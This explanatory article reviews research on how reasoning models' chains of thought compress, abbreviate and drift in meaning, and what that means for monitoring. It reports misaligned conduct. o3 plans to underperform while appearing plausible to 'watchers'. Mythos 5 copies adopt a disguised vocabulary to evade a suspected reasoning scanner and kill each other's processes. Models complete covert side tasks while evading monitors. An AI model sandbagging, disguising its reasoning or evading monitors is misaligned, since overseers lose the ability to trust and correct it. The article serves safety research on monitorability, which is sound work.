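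A model can become terser by reading terse text, even without training or instructions. Hristov had a second model rewrite the earlier reasoning of several open-weight models as compact notes partway through a task. Each model then continued once from the original and once from the rewritten version. The models wrote less reasoning after the compact notes in 151 of 172 comparisons, with median reductions of 20% to 50% across models. Rewording the earlier reasoning without shortening it made almost no difference to later length, but this control is imperfect because the reworded versions also led to more wrong answers.

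### Three ways to get shorter

The length of a chain of thought is the number of steps multiplied by the average number of tokens per step. Suppose a 1,000-token chain of thought has 20 steps of 50 tokens each. The model can halve the length by writing only 10 of those steps, or by writing all 20 in 25 tokens each. If the answer is correct, R is 0.90 either way.

A model can drop some reasoning steps without losing anything it needs. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models repeatedly double-check their work after reaching the correct answer. Training against this made responses about 50% shorter and lowered accuracy by about 2%. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a similar effect from another training method. The average number of steps fell from 218 to 81, and words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark hesitation or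 a change of direction, became 79% less frequent. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The remaining steps can still be in full sentences.

A model can also shorten its reasoning by answering sooner, which may leave out useful steps. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues at Xiaomi continued compression training for too long, and every run collapsed. The model learned to give wrong answers immediately, without any reasoning. They attribute this to a loophole like the one in the worked example. Their penalty applied only to problems the model always got right, so the model could avoid it by giving wrong answers.

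Shortened reasoning is shorthand only if it states the same steps in fewer tokens. Shorthand can still be easy to read, as the lollipop equation shows. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary for phrases that recur in its reasoning, so the model can write a whole phrase as one token. The text stays readable and keeps all its steps, but this shortens the reasoning by only 8.1% on average, much less than methods that remove content.

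In most real cases, reasoning gets shorter partly through shorthand and partly through leaving things out. Chain of Draft replaces sentences with an equation, which is shorthand, and also omits remarks the calculation didn't need. With Hristov's compact notes, some of the shortening came from less checking. In a small coding study, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote at least 350 tokens of reasoning before submitting a finished program in 61% of its successful runs with the original notes, and in none with the compact ones.

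### When stopping sooner looks like shorthand

Final lengths and scores don't show whether a model has compressed its reasoning or left some of it out. If it gets the same accuracy with 500 tokens as with 1,000, it may have packed the same reasoning into half the space, or it may have written the same first 500 tokens as before and then answered, skipping the check it used to do next.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, compared pairs of runs on the same question to distinguish denser writing from stopping earlier. They cut off unfinished reasoning at the same number of tokens in both runs and made the model answer from what it had written so far. If the shorter run is denser, it should be further along at the cut and answer more accurately. If it only stops earlier, the two runs should do about equally well while both are unfinished.

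In one test, a prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concision shortened the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B by 12–17%. At equal lengths, the differences in accuracy were small and went in both directions, from −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and from −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of ten-option questions. So the shorter reasoning did not consistently make more progress in the same number of tokens. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens had little effect, increasing the typical length on GPQA-Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

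The other test used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which have settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. Completed low- and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort runs cut off at the same length. On its own, this would suggest that the lower settings make the model reason much more densely.

To find the source of the lower-effort runs' lead, Carlon and colleagues cut all the runs off at 512 tokens and grouped the pairs by which runs had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the lead. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to 3.2 points, and the accuracy differences within those pairs were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the lead therefore came from comparing finished runs with unfinished ones. High effort could still be more accurate when the model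 was allowed to finish.

One instruction seemed to change the reasoning itself. When Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with the instruction. Either denser writing or stating a tentative answer early could explain this.

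The matched-length test measures how much progress a model makes per token, not how the text looks. A model could drop verbs and abbreviate nouns without making more progress per token, and the test would show no difference. DeepSeek V3.2 does something like this, though it would be an odd response to a length penalty.

### What DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations cost

*The Unintelligibility Is Ours* (2026), the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, examines V3.2's reasoning closely. The model is a good subject because anyone can read its chain of thought, and because DeepSeek trained it with both a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. The post uses puzzles that require the model to order several events, named after animals, from a list of constraints. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, so the model is very unlikely to have seen a given one before.

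V3.2 begins these puzzles in mostly complete sentences, occasionally dropping a verb, but its writing becomes much more clipped later in the same chain of thought. Forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", become rarer, and this happens at different sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Spaces after punctuation also disappear, so "1, 2, 3, 4" becomes "1,2,3,4". Sometimes a Chinese word such as 至少 ("at least") appears in an English line, despite the reward for keeping to one language. The model also abbreviates the animals' names, such as "Dg" for the dog and "Fs" for the fish.

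These four abbreviations save no tokens, which are what the length penalty counts, though they look very much like a code the model invented to escape it. "Dg" and "Fs" take two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" take one. "Ct" and "Bd" take one token each, the same as "Cat" and "Bird". The post also tests a longer passage that uses the short names, which takes 92 tokens as written and 89 with the missing letters restored.

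Leaving out letters saves effort for someone writing by hand, but it can make a model use more tokens. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually have vocabularies built from strings that occur often in a large body of text. A common word like "Dog" therefore gets its own token, while a rare string like "Dg" has to be assembled from pieces.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025), an earlier study with similar results, tested 31 prompts that asked for shorter reasoning in different ways. One asked models to abbreviate words as much as possible, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began its response with "Slvng fr rdr f Z18". Another asked them not to use proper grammar. On a set of mathematics questions, all five models used more tokens when abbreviating than when ignoring grammar. GPT-4o averaged 275 tokens with abbreviations, 189 without proper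 grammar, and about 585 when asked only to think step by step. The prompts may also have changed how many steps the models wrote, so these figures don't isolate the effect of abbreviations.

Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy depended much more on the length of the reasoning than on its style. Most of the prompts fell on nearly the same curve of accuracy against length, whether they produced bullet points, bare equations or Chinese. A much more efficient style would have reached the same accuracy with clearly fewer tokens. But these were older models following instructions, and a model trained for months under a length penalty might learn a more efficient style.

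The 92-token comparison is limited because it restores the missing letters but not the missing words. Leaving out "is" normally saves a token, and in many tokenisers so does leaving out the space before a digit. So V3.2's style probably combines habits that save tokens with habits that waste them, and overall it may still use fewer tokens than full sentences. A better test would also restore the missing verbs and articles, and count tokens across many chains of thought instead of a single passage.

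### Imitation or selection

The post concludes that V3.2 is imitating how people write when they work through a problem quickly, rather than inventing an efficient code. The wasteful abbreviations support this, because they would make sense in a person's notes but don't save tokens.

The post's other clue is a spelling mistake in one chain of thought, where a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters differ, but both are pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by sound can easily select the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the mistake from people who do. This is good evidence that some of the Chinese comes from hasty human writing, but we can't infer much about the clipped English from a single typo.

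Xu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed examples to use Chain of Draft well. This is evidence against the imitation hypothesis, because a model that had absorbed plenty of human shorthand should not have needed them. However, reinforcement learning may need very little shorthand to start from. If a model writes clipped lines only occasionally, but they tend to appear in attempts with high rewards, training will make them common. V3.2 may also have learned from text that earlier reasoning models wrote, in which case some of its shorthand would have come from people only indirectly.

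The best evidence that length pressure produces shorthand comes from Li and colleagues at Xiaomi. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B for accuracy alone, added a length penalty, removed it, and then repeated the cycle. Under the penalty, the model's writing became what they call "telegraphic", with lines such as "cosine even, sine odd". When they removed the penalty, the writing largely went back to ordinary language. This happened in both cycles, so the penalty is very likely the cause. They judged the style by reading examples and also counted the word "but", which became rarer under the penalty and more common again afterwards.

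The change was also fast, with the first period of compression lasting 15 training steps and the second only 10. That seems too short for a model to develop a new notation, but it could easily be enough to shift the model towards a way of writing it already had. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. The length penalty makes clipped writing common, and its form comes from human text. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the model produces, and a model trained on human text will sometimes write something like people's notes but will hardly ever produce an optimal code by chance.

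On this account, "Dg" is a side effect of training, which gives credit to every token in a successful attempt. Jose explains the strange words in QwQ's reasoning the same way. If V3.2 tends to abbreviate in the same passages where it drops verbs, and dropping verbs saves more tokens than abbreviating wastes, training will strengthen both habits.

The penalty per token is the same throughout a chain of thought, so it doesn't directly explain why V3.2 gets terser as it goes on. One explanation is that later lines can rely on names and facts from earlier ones, so the model can safely leave more out. People's notes get shorter for the same reason. Another is that the model copies its own recent style, as Hristov's experiment suggests, so a few clipped lines lead to more. In Hristov's first comparison, which used two models, the reduction grew from 9% in the first turn after the rewrite to 56%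 in the third, although by then the models' earlier actions had also begun to differ.

### Evidence that would separate them

The two views differ most in what they predict about stronger pressure. If V3.2 copied its style as a whole from people, more pressure should produce more of that style, and someone used to reading rough notes could still follow much of it. If training can shape the text token by token, a stronger penalty should eventually replace "Dg" with whatever takes the fewest tokens, and the text could become unlike anything a person would write.

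Comparing two models DeepSeek has released, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, could help show whether a length penalty causes shorthand. DeepSeek trained Speciale with a reduced length penalty, and DeepSeek (2025) describes V3.2 as balancing reasoning against length and Speciale as needing more tokens. If Speciale's writing is as clipped as V3.2's at the same point in the same puzzles, the penalty is probably not the main cause. If Speciale writes in fuller sentences, that would be only weak evidence that the penalty selects for shorthand, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale on different data and with an additional reward method for mathematical proofs.

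A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model with different values of λ, including zero, and keep everything else the same. Researchers could compare the number of tokens per step and the frequency of words like "is" at matching points in the reasoning. The writing should get more clipped as λ rises if length pressure selects for the style, but should be about equally clipped at every value if imitation alone explains it.

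A variation on this would show how precisely the pressure acts. One copy of the model would be penalized for each token and another for each character. "Dg" has fewer characters than "Dog" but uses more tokens. If training shapes individual abbreviations, forms like "Dg" should spread in the model penalized per character and disappear in the one penalized per token. If the model is copying a human style as a whole, they should appear alongside the dropped verbs in both.

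Researchers could test whether a model is moving beyond human shorthand by measuring how probable its reasoning is under the original pretrained model, the version from before any reinforcement learning. Rough human notes should be fairly probable under that model because its training data included many of them, at least once a few lines have established the style. If the probability falls steadily as λ rises, without a drop in accuracy, the model is probably developing a notation of its own.

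## How words in the reasoning acquire private meanings

Semantic drift is a gradual change in what words mean in a model's reasoning, away from ordinary usage. It can happen without any pressure to be brief, and it can leave the grammar intact. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give an example from a small Llama model they had trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In the problem, John takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers him 30% off, and the model has to find the cost of the grooming. The model wrote that the cost of the dog was $100 and that the total cost of the dog after the discount was $70, then gave $70 as the cost of the grooming.

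In this solution, "the cost of the dog" means the cost of grooming it, though a literal reader would think John had bought a dog at a discount. The sentences are complete and the answer is correct. Another copy of the model, trained on worked solutions, used the words normally and needed only two short lines. The text with the odd meaning was the longer of the two, and shorthand like "20 - x = 12" can be both short and clear.

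A shift in a word's meaning is also harder to notice than shorthand. Anyone reading "cosine even, sine odd" can see that words are missing and knows to supply them, but a sentence about the cost of the dog looks like ordinary English, so readers may not realize that it needs interpreting.

### How a word drifts

Outcome-based training rewards results rather than wording, so a model's choice of words can change by chance. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds four times, for an average reward of 0.5. The word "watchers" appears in two attempts, both successful, and each has an advantage of +0.5. The word "graders" appears in one success and one failure, and their advantages cancel out. Training now makes "watchers" more likely, even if neither word had any effect on the answers. The next batch might favour "graders" instead. For a word with no connection to success, these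 effects average out to zero over many batches, but they rarely cancel exactly. The vocabulary can therefore drift, and the reward doesn't correct it.

Human languages also change partly by chance. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016) uses a model from population genetics to separate drift, in which learners copy whichever forms they happen to hear, from selection, in which some forms spread because they are easier to learn or work better. The paper rules out chance alone for some historical changes but not others. People discussing AI use "drift" for both, which causes some confusion about whether a word that has drifted must be useful.

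A word can also spread because it accompanies something useful, which is how Jose explains QwQ's strange words. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

This explains why a word becomes common, but its meaning changes only if the model also starts to read it differently. If "watchers" often comes just before reasoning about hidden tests in attempts that succeed, training strengthens the link between the word and that reasoning. Writing "watchers" then makes the model more likely to reason about hidden tests, an effect that the word's dictionary definition doesn't describe.

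Researchers saw something similar in older experiments where AI agents learned to communicate with each other. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of that research, distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Structural drift affects the form of the language, and most shorthand is of this kind. In pragmatic drift, the speaker and listener adapt to each other until their messages mean something different to them than to a person. A chain of thought is especially prone to pragmatic drift because the same network writes and reads it, so every training update changes both writer and reader.

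Text can stay fluent while its words change meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes a translation game in which agents passed a message through an intermediate language. Training rewarded only the success of the final translation, and the intermediate language drifted. Adding a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift somewhat, but the words still lost their intended meanings. Those agents were much simpler than today's models, but the result is a reason not to treat good grammar as proof that words have kept their usual meanings.

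Developers often prepare a new model for reinforcement learning by training it to imitate an older model's reasoning, and the new model copies the older one's odd words along with its methods. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-5 on a lot of output from o3, its reasoning model from 2025, and several of o3's strangest words also appear in GPT-5's reasoning. The two models therefore shouldn't count as independent cases of drift.

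### What the theory permits

Sullivan and Koller give a mathematical definition of drift:

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here x is a problem, z the reasoning and y the answer. P is the probability that people would write z and y, and π is the probability that the model would. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how badly the model's probabilities predict what people would write, and E_x averages this over problems. A model that writes exactly as people do has a drift of 0. Drift grows without limit as the model's probability of writing things people might well write approaches zero.

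Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on how far a model's wording can drift from human language, because any amount of drift is possible without lowering the reward. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of texts, does set a limit, because the model must keep giving those texts a reasonable probability. But that limit may be high, and a model trained on another model's drifted reasoning will learn the drift.

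Sullivan and Koller make clear that the proof shows only that drift can happen. They cite other work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. They propose that drift appears mainly when a task is new to the model, so that training has to produce new behaviour instead of making existing behaviour more common.

Their third theorem states that raising any cap on drift raises the maximum achievable reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable without holding back performance. The theorem doesn't support this, because their definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right half the time. A model gets it right 99% of the time, and its reasoning for each answer is just what people who gave that answer would write. Its drift is about 1.6. If its accuracy rises to 99.99%, its drift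 rises to about 3.9, although its reasoning is no harder to read. As its accuracy approaches 100%, its drift grows without limit.

Sullivan and Koller argue that even when only the answers change, the meaning of the reasoning changes too. They say that on a problem people can't solve, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers. But a model could also write correct reasoning in plain English that people could follow, even though they would rarely have come up with it.

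The researchers trained each of three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on GSM8K in five reinforcement learning runs and five supervised runs. To measure legibility, they showed three other small models part of a chain of thought without the question and had them guess which answer it was leading to.

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even between versions with similar accuracy. Qwen's was about equally easy to follow after either kind of training. This fits the researchers' hypothesis, because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Counting either its first or its last answer, it got about 61% right before training and 79% after reinforcement learning, while Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%.

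Separate runs also seemed to drift in different directions. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at predicting the answers of their sister runs than the supervised models were at predicting theirs. If this holds for larger models, a monitor trained the same way as the model it watches might still not share its vocabulary.

The main weakness is the comparison with supervised models, which had learned from clear worked solutions and so would have been easier to follow even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing. Measuring the same models before any training would have shown whether their legibility fell. Novelty is also hard to separate from ability, because the one model that already knew the task was also the best at it.

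### o3's vocabulary

Most of the evidence from a large model comes from o3. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues published a paper on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. An appendix compares word frequencies in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as frequent in the reasoning. Other unusually frequent words included "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade".

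The ratios can be this large because the words are rare elsewhere. If a word appears once in ten million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate is about once in every 170 words. The ratios don't show how the uses are distributed. One chain of thought that repeats a word fifty times counts as much as fifty that each use it once, and o3 did sometimes repeat these words in long loops.

The words were more common when o3 answered GPQA's science questions than in tests for scheming. 1a3orn cites figures showing that, compared with ordinary text, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent on the science questions and 6,943 times as frequent on the scheming tests. This is good evidence that o3 wasn't using the word to hide its intentions, since it had more reason to hide them on the scheming tests. In one chemistry answer, o3 discusses the position of a double bond in ordinary technical language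 and then adds "But vantage illusions parted."

Phrases like this probably don't mean anything. The blogger nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a string of words it often uses until it worked out what they meant. It tried counting letters, taking the first letter of each word and replacing the words with synonyms. Then it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, apparently without connecting this to the string it was studying. Another user put some of the words into a prompt, and o3 ignored them and did the task. When the user replaced them with random words, o3 remarked on the nonsense and its output changed.

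Schoen objects that a model may be able to use words in its reasoning even if it can't explain them when asked. This could be true of o3, because training may have taught it to treat its reasoning and a user's message differently. Still, o3's failure to explain the words shows that asking the model is not a reliable way to decode them.

### Working out what a word means

A frequency count easily finds "marinade", but it can miss ordinary words with new senses. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which looks at such words in an early version of o3. Metagaming is reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised from outside the story the task presents. The study covers a period of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning before OpenAI gave the model any safety training.

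During this stretch, the model began to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the terms only by reading many transcripts. They then measured how often each term referred to something outside the story, at several points in training and in five test scenarios. The terms were rare early on but became more common, and a larger share of their uses came to refer to outside oversight.

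The meaning of "watchers" is fairly clear from context. In a passage quoted by 1a3orn, o3 plans to do badly on purpose and writes that it wants to "appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". Nobody in the task has that role, so the watchers are probably whoever evaluates the model. "Scoreboard" is harder to interpret because in a game it could mean the game's own scores, so a reader has to check each use against the scenario.

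The rising share of outside references doesn't by itself prove that the words changed meaning. The model was also metagaming more, so it had more reason to mention graders of every kind, and "watchers" is a natural word for people who watch. Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation for the rise, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. A better test would check whether "watchers" replaces plainer terms over time in passages that clearly refer to a grader.

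"Redwood" is a stronger example. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model uses "Redwood" for almost anything related to safety research or evaluations. Across the five scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" even more often than "OpenAI". The evaluator METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to Redwood. That attribution was wrong if "Redwood" meant the organisation, but it may have been right if the word had become a general label for safety tests. A monitor needs to know which meaning applies, but may not be able to tell from the sentence alone.

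Schoen used the same approach on "autop", which o3 wrote in phrases such as "OpenAI autop grader". Schoen thinks it is a loose general term rather than the name of a particular program that o3 had read about, because o3 used it for many different parts of the testing software. Schoen also thinks it may come from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically. Its use rose from almost nothing during capabilities training.

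Analysts don't always agree on what these words mean. Schoen thinks o3 often uses "Myself" for the voice that writes the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT, which writes the answer. nostalgebraist at first thought so too but became less sure, because the word can usually be replaced with "I" or "we". An excerpt in OpenAI's study fits both readings. The model describes "Myself" as the internal channel in one line and writes "Myself as ChatGPT" shortly afterwards.

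### Where the loops came from

OpenAI's released version of o3 wrote repetitive strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" much more often than the version before safety training. Schoen concludes that safety training caused most of this repetition. That training included supervised learning applied directly to the reasoning, and Schoen had not expected it to make the reasoning less readable.

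The private senses of "watchers" and "Redwood" predated safety training, so they have a different origin from most of the loops. The distinction also matters for monitoring, because a reader can easily spot a loop and often skip it, but "watchers" appears in an otherwise sensible sentence, and misreading it can change what the model appears to admit.

Training on a model's reasoning may not be a straightforward way to make it readable. Supervised training pulls a model towards its examples, as Sullivan and Koller's theorem implies, but it can also have side effects that don't appear in the examples. Only OpenAI has the checkpoints needed to determine which part of o3's safety training produced the loops.

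### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that outcome-based training makes words change meaning unless something counteracts it, but doesn't expect models to invent a language from scratch. Schoen also thinks the change can probably be counteracted with little effort. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, who also wrote *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, regard o3 as an outlier. They think readability depends on the details of training, especially the reasoning a model learns to write before reinforcement learning.

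The best evidence for Schoen's view is the metagaming study, because it follows one model through training and finds words taking on new senses before safety training could have caused them. Schoen also cites other developers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first showing it readable examples, and found that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Meta reported that its code model produced less gibberish early in reinforcement learning but could produce more later, when some of the attempts containing it succeeded.

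A model that mixes languages or writes gibberish has not clearly changed what its words mean. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, and every word may keep its usual meaning when they do. Gibberish may have no meaning at all. Both cases show that hard-to-read text can persist under outcome-based training, which makes semantic drift more plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

But nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many other model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and finds all of it much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist argues that if training naturally led to o3's style, at least one other developer using a simple recipe should have produced it too. 1a3orn adds that a few new terms don't make a new language, and that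 children can invent more in minutes.

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* used to be the main counterexample from outside OpenAI, since it also found frequent gibberish in R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. But the company that hosted R1 for the experiment had probably set the model up badly. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated the R1 test with Jose's code and a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no chain of thought scored above 5.

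With the new host, R1's correct answers also rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and its wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. That makes it hard to argue that the new host was running a damaged version that happened to write clearly. Jose found the result convincing and agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the original data. R1's gibberish should no longer count as evidence of what training does to language. Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but isn't confident of that.

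The readable models are weaker evidence than they appear, because outsiders rarely know how developers trained them. Schoen suspects that many developers, deliberately or by accident, put pressure on the reasoning to look like good English. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it directly rewarded or penalised reasoning in models before Claude 4.5. It then stopped, but it still trained later models on reasoning from the earlier ones, and graders saw some reasoning by mistake. Clear reasoning from Claude therefore can't show how a model would reason without that pressure.

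nostalgebraist replies that this makes Schoen's view too easy to defend. If a model writes strangely, that supports the view, and if it writes clearly, its developer must have used a countermeasure. It is a fair complaint about arguments from models whose training is secret. It is also odd to assume that an accidental leak to Anthropic's graders kept Claude readable when OpenAI's deliberate training on o3's reasoning made the loops worse.

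1a3orn first suspected that published excerpts exaggerated o3's strangeness, but accepted that the odd words were common after seeing the frequency data. Later OpenAI models give mixed evidence about whether the problem is going away. Some published reasoning from GPT-5.2 has none of o3's odd words. But when Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, tested GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context.

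Part of the disagreement is about whether to look for strange phrases or for ordinary words with new meanings. A reader of a few hundred chains of thought will notice "vantage illusions parted", and its absence from other models is good evidence that o3's extreme style is unusual. The same reader could easily miss a new sense of "scoreboard", which OpenAI's researchers found only after extensive review with access to the training checkpoints. No one has published a comparable search of other developers' models, so their readable prose is weak evidence that every ordinary word in it has kept its usual meaning.

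Small changes in meaning are therefore probably fairly common, and o3's more extreme habits probably are not. The first claim is less certain, because the most detailed evidence comes from a single training run.

The two views differ on what happens when a model that starts with clear reasoning goes through long outcome-based training with no further pressure on its wording. Schoen's view implies that more and more of its terms will take on private senses as training continues, while nostalgebraist and 1a3orn's view implies that the clear start should keep the reasoning readable. To test this, the developer would have to check what particular words refer to at each stage, since a general legibility score could stay the same while "watchers" and "scoreboard" changed meaning.

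## Dense reasoning behind plain replies in Anthropic's 2026 models

A model can reason in one style and reply in another because training for readability mostly applies to the replies. The people or grader models that rate a chatbot's replies normally get only the text after the marker that ends the reasoning. Their ratings add a readability term q to the correctness score c, so the reward becomes R = c + q, and neither term depends on the chain of thought.

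Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the reply earns another 0.5 for readability if it is clear or 0.1 if it is cryptic. A correct attempt with a clear reply then gets 1.5 whether its reasoning is clear or cryptic, while one with a cryptic reply gets 1.1. Training therefore makes clear writing more likely in the reply, after the marker, and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning before it. The model processes the marker like any other token, so it can learn to change style when the marker appears.

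Tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software, stay conventional for a different reason. A command that contains an invented abbreviation usually fails, and the task may fail with it. Rewarding the task's result is therefore enough to keep commands in standard form, even if nobody reads them.

The styles of the reasoning and the replies may not stay fully separate. The same network writes both, so training on replies could also make the reasoning more readable. The reasoning could in turn affect the replies, because it is in the model's context when it answers, and Hristov's experiment suggests that models pick up the style of the text in their context. Anthropic's 2026 models show a sharp separation between the two styles, but also some mixing.

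### The card puzzle

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report of test results, describes the model's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. The writing is usually dense, full of jargon or telegraphic, and in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible.

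The worst examples come from training. Anthropic had two older Claude models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, and researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts. Mythos 5's reasoning became illegible during long attempts at a few types of task, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before a tool call or a reply to a person.

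A card puzzle produced the most extreme writing, and produced it most often. Near the end of training, in most attempts with long reasoning, Mythos 5 started the puzzle in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic doesn't give a percentage or say how much reasoning counts as long.

The published excerpt joins almost every word to the next with a hyphen. It uses arrows for both moves and dependencies, and rows of skulls for bad outcomes. It also contains a German swearword and "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

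Even so, someone who knows solitaire can work out part of it. The notation fits a game like FreeCell, where the player builds columns of cards in alternating colours and can park single cards in a few spare cells. Labels such as "t1" and "t6" are probably columns, "celled" means parked, and "FULL" means no cell is free. The model writes {6♠}+2, then {6♠ 9♥}+1, then {6♠ 9♥ 4♣} and "FULL", which suggests there are three cells.

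In plain English, that passage reads roughly as follows. Parking the six of spades leaves two cells free. Digging into the first column means parking the nine of hearts, and digging into the second means parking the four of clubs, which fills the last two cells. Next is the sixth column. Its nine of diamonds and eight of spades can move onto the ten of clubs, but the eight of hearts needs a cell and none is free.

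So the model is looking for an order of moves that never requires four cells at once, and in this passage it rules one out. The passage is shorthand for real reasoning, unlike o3's "vantage illusions parted", which probably means nothing. Other parts are much harder to understand. The model calls the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER" and refers to a "window" for each card, which may be the period when the card occupies a cell. Anthropic doesn't print the starting layout, so nobody outside the company can check such guesses. With the layout, a reader would understand more of the text, but probably not all of it.

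### Density outside training

Anthropic also tested the finished model in an automated audit. An investigator model put it through about 2,900 sessions of simulated scenarios, including ordinary work and attempts at misuse, and a judge model scored the transcripts. One measure was illegible thinking, which Anthropic defines as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on it than the three comparison models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

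A separate measure covered unfaithful thinking, where the reasoning would mislead a reader about what the reply will say, or the reverse. Mythos 5 showed about as much of it as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much less than Sonnet 4.6. The reasoning therefore became harder to follow without a matching rise in detected unfaithfulness. But a judge can compare reasoning with a reply only as far as it can follow the reasoning, so the finding on unfaithfulness is less certain than the finding that the reasoning became harder to follow.

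The example Anthropic prints from the audit is much milder than the card puzzle, since a reader can follow it after looking up one word. Mythos 5 was investigating apparent tampering with its experiment files and wrote that the backup file "证明 original dead=7". The Chinese word means "prove", and the number refers to features in a neural network that never became active.

In another case, the change of vocabulary was deliberate. Several copies of Mythos 5 were solving mathematics problems and, because of a setup fault, sharing files and a working directory. They began to kill each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a safeguard was scanning their reasoning for keywords and killing processes in response, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed this kind of conflict only once in its monitoring of internal use, but it shows that a model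 may change its wording to evade a reader it thinks is obstructing its task. This is a different problem from notation that gets denser as a puzzle goes on.

### How far density hid the reasoning

Mythos 5's dense writing did not appear to hide misconduct from a monitor in Anthropic's SHADE-Arena test. In this test, a model does an ordinary task while trying to complete a covert side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. It mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt, although the prompt told it not to and warned that the monitor would see its reasoning.

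Mythos 5 succeeded in 14.4% of attempts when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic then searched for a prompt that would help the model evade a monitor that could see it. The best prompt made the model reason in a rigid template with no room to discuss the side task, and raised its success rate against that monitor to 9.2%. Omitting the incriminating content defeated the monitor much more often than Mythos 5's usual dense style did.

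Another test used physics and competition mathematics questions with only a few known routes to the answer. A judge model checked whether the reasoning behind each correct answer stated one of those routes. Mythos 5's reasoning did so about as often as that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic treats this as a sign that a model isn't skipping steps or reasoning illegibly. But the test is a weak check on legibility, because a judge looking for a particular theorem can recognise it in a fragment. These questions may also not produce the very long attempts in which the card notation appeared.

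Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute were more pessimistic. They concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, partly because it could often complete both an ordinary task and a harmful side task without writing any reasoning. Mythos 5 also obeyed constraints on its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. These findings concern missing text and control over content, not dense notation.

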